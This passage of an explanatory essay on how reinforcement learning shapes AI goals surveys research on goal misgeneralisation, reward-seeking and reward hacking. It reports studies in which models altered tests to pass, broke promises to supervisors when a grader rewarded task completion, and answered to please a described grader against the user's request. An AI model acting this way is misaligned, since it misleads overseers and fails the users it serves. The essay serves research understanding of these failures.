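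Other cases are harder to predict. An agent trained on a yellow diagonal line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) usually found that shape mattered more than color. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as red crosses and black diamonds in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on one object, and the other 96 trained on one and then another. Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes with every possible pair of 24 objects, 276 pairs in all, and recorded which object it reached first.

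Training had never required the agents to choose between objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and used the Bradley–Terry formula to predict choices. The scores correctly predicted which object was more popular in about 90% of the held-out pairs.

Agents still favored features of their first object after training on a second object that lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the agents learned much less about the second object's new features. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then black crosses would mostly learn to like crosses. Reversing the order of the two stages could greatly change the final preferences. Language models are also trained in several stages, so the last reward may not determine their aims either, but these mazes are far too simple to show how strong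 the effect would be.

### Does the system come to want the reward?

A system could also learn to pursue the reward itself, the way a robot might press its own reward button instead of doing its job. Alex Turner calls such a system a reward optimizer. If it had to choose between getting the reward and completing the task, it would reliably choose the reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that policy-gradient training is unlikely to produce such a system.

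His argument starts from the role of reward in the update R · ∇ log π(a), where it determines how much more likely an action becomes. The policy usually doesn't receive the reward as an input. A controller learning to oil a squealing machine has to detect the squealing, but it doesn't need to represent its score.

Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to notice the trash and pick it up. If the robot later learns how the button works, it has no habit of acting to get the button pressed. It may even have a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would train it to press again, and it would then put away less trash.

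Turner argues that selecting systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that aim for reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people care more about food, friends and love. Some learning algorithms are proven to eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

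Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on the post. He expects that once a system understands its situation well, it will get more reward by choosing whatever it predicts will be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training will gradually favor the first approach. Limited exploration would prevent this only if the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he considers an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that a system trained on human feedback could almost always do slightly better by working out what would get the highest rating.

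CoinRun makes this objection more worrying, because exceptions in just 2% of levels were enough to make the agent pursue the coin. If 2% of the tests used to train a coding model are wrong, a model that does what the tests check will score 100%, while one that does the task will score 98%. The model would then learn from those exceptions to follow the tests.

Steve Byrnes took a position in between. He wrote that a system might come to want the task, the reward or both, depending on its early experience, and he would weaken Turner's claim to say that it won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. The weaker claim seems theoretically right, since Turner's argument shows that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but not that it is rare. Turner himself expected weaker, secondary desires for reward, and said he hadn't yet analyzed training that starts from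 a pretrained language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so if it considers them while working on a task, training can reinforce that behavior too.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Some language models write about how their work will be scored. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, that such reasoning became more common during part of the reinforcement learning that made OpenAI's o3 more capable. But a model can write about its grader without acting on those thoughts, and vice versa.

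Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore tested whether a model's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that favors a certain Python style and users who favor the alternative, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then wrote programs. For a style f, the measure is

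gap = (rate of f when the grader favors f) − (rate of f when the grader favors the alternative)

If the first copy uses f in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that followed the users' preferences instead would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both the users and the grader would have a gap near zero. In the documents, the users' preferences need to conflict with what the grader rewards. Otherwise, a helpful model might treat whatever the grader rewards as what users want.

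To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

They then applied it to honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. Some documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and others described the reverse. The models came from early and late in a reinforcement learning run on o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

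| Point in training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model was honest mostly when it judged that the grader rewarded honesty. Its tendency to side with the grader on coding style also rose during the run, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, while its preferences between other authorities changed little.

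These results fit Christiano's prediction better than Turner's, but they don't show that the model was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish a task still finishes the task. The test also doesn't distinguish between valuing the grader's approval for its own sake and valuing it as a way to get something else. The results describe unfinished models on coding tasks, not the public version of o3.

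There is also some evidence from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, where a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward.

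### When cheating spreads

Suppose a model earns full marks by altering its tests so that they always pass. It might learn only that trick, or it might learn to seek approval regardless of what the user wanted. Either way, it would earn the same reward in training, and its behavior would differ only on other tasks.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit their training scores also behaved worse on unrelated tests. Højmark and colleagues cite this study as evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those in training. Their explanation is that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

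Their own measurements support part of this explanation. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models to hack their rewards. In the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. The test involved harmless choices of coding style, so learning to cheat had changed the model's behavior even where there was nothing to cheat on. The effect was far smaller in the other model, based on Kimi K2.5, which Redwood says had also learned to hack less thoroughly. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, and following a grader's coding style preferences is much less serious than sabotage or deception.

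**Inoculation prompting** can reduce the spread by changing the training prompt so that it permits or asks for the hack. If the prompt says to make the tests pass by any means, a model that alters the tests is following instructions, so the reward no longer reinforces disobeying them. Several studies, including the Anthropic one, found this helpful. Højmark and colleagues describe the benefit as partial and cite 2026 work by Dubiński and colleagues in which models still generalized in undesirable ways.

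Penalizing the bad behavior directly may not work well either, because the model could learn only that this grader penalizes that behavior in this setting. In a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, training against misbehavior carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

### When the prompt states the goal

The CoinRun agent had the same goal in every level, but a language model gets a new one in almost every prompt. Developers want the model to learn a general rule of working out the goal from the prompt and pursuing it.

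Animals also change goals from moment to moment. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of a rat that prefers routes to food when hungry and routes to water when thirsty. The rat's goals change, but the way they depend on its condition stays the same. Similarly, training shapes how a language model's behavior depends on the prompt, and that dependence stays the same when the prompt changes.

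Varying the goal removes some of the ambiguity. Suppose half the prompts ask a model to sort the factory's orders by due date and half ask it to sort them by customer. A model that always sorts by due date scores 0.5 on average, while one that follows the prompt scores 1. If 98% of the prompts ask for due dates, the model that always sorts by due date scores 0.98. If all of them do, it scores 1 without reading the instruction, as with the Sokoban puzzles whose commands never changed.

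As long as the grader checks what the prompt asks, "do what the prompt asks" and "do what the grader checks" earn the same reward, however varied the prompts are. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a case where the two goals called for different answers. A user asked a late version of the model from the o3 run for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

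The researchers chose this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common such behavior is. In their tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of the model from the o3 run aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42% of attempts.

Researchers can describe the grader in the prompt to test whether a model pursues the goal it was scored on, but the results are difficult to interpret because the model may recognize the test. In one case, a model sided with the users and explained that graders would reward this. A researcher who looked only at its answer would have mistaken it for loyalty to the users.

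### Does the system have goals of its own?

So far, a system's goal has meant whatever it reliably steers toward. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin asks what it takes for a goal to belong to a system, and argues that reinforcement learning can give a system goals but supervised learning can't.

Butlin compares an image classifier with a program that learns to play Atari games. The classifier names what a picture shows and then receives the right label. Its answer has no effect on the next picture, so it can't learn to give one answer in order to make a later one easier. The game player's moves affect what it sees next, and its training credits earlier moves for the rewards they made possible. It can therefore learn to make a move that earns nothing now because of what the move leads to. Butlin holds that a system is an agent with goals only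 if its learning is sensitive in this way to how its outputs affect its later inputs and its success over an episode.

By this standard, a model that has only learned to predict the next word isn't an agent, even when it writes long texts, because its outputs didn't affect its inputs during training. A model trained with a reward at the end of each response seems to be one, because its tokens affect its later inputs.

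Rejection sampling uses a supervised loss, but with fresh samples it is equivalent to a policy gradient, so it would be odd to say that one method gives the model goals and the other doesn't. On Butlin's account, whether a model has goals must therefore depend on the whole training process, including how a score selects the answers, and not on the loss function alone.

Butlin also uses "goal" in a different sense from Langosco and colleagues. The post *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* calls the two senses target states and success metrics. In CoinRun, the success metric was reward, which training used to keep or change the agent's behavior. The target state was the end of the level, which the agent steered toward. Butlin ties goals to the success metric, so on his view the agent that runs past the coin seems to be failing at its own goal, while on Langosco and colleagues'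 view it is succeeding at a different goal.

Butlin's sense of "goal" is more useful for explaining where behavior came from than for predicting what a system will do next. He holds that a supervised learner that copies a reinforcement learner's action in every situation has no goals, because its own learning was never sensitive to consequences. But a perfect copy of the CoinRun agent would run past the coin in the same levels as the original.
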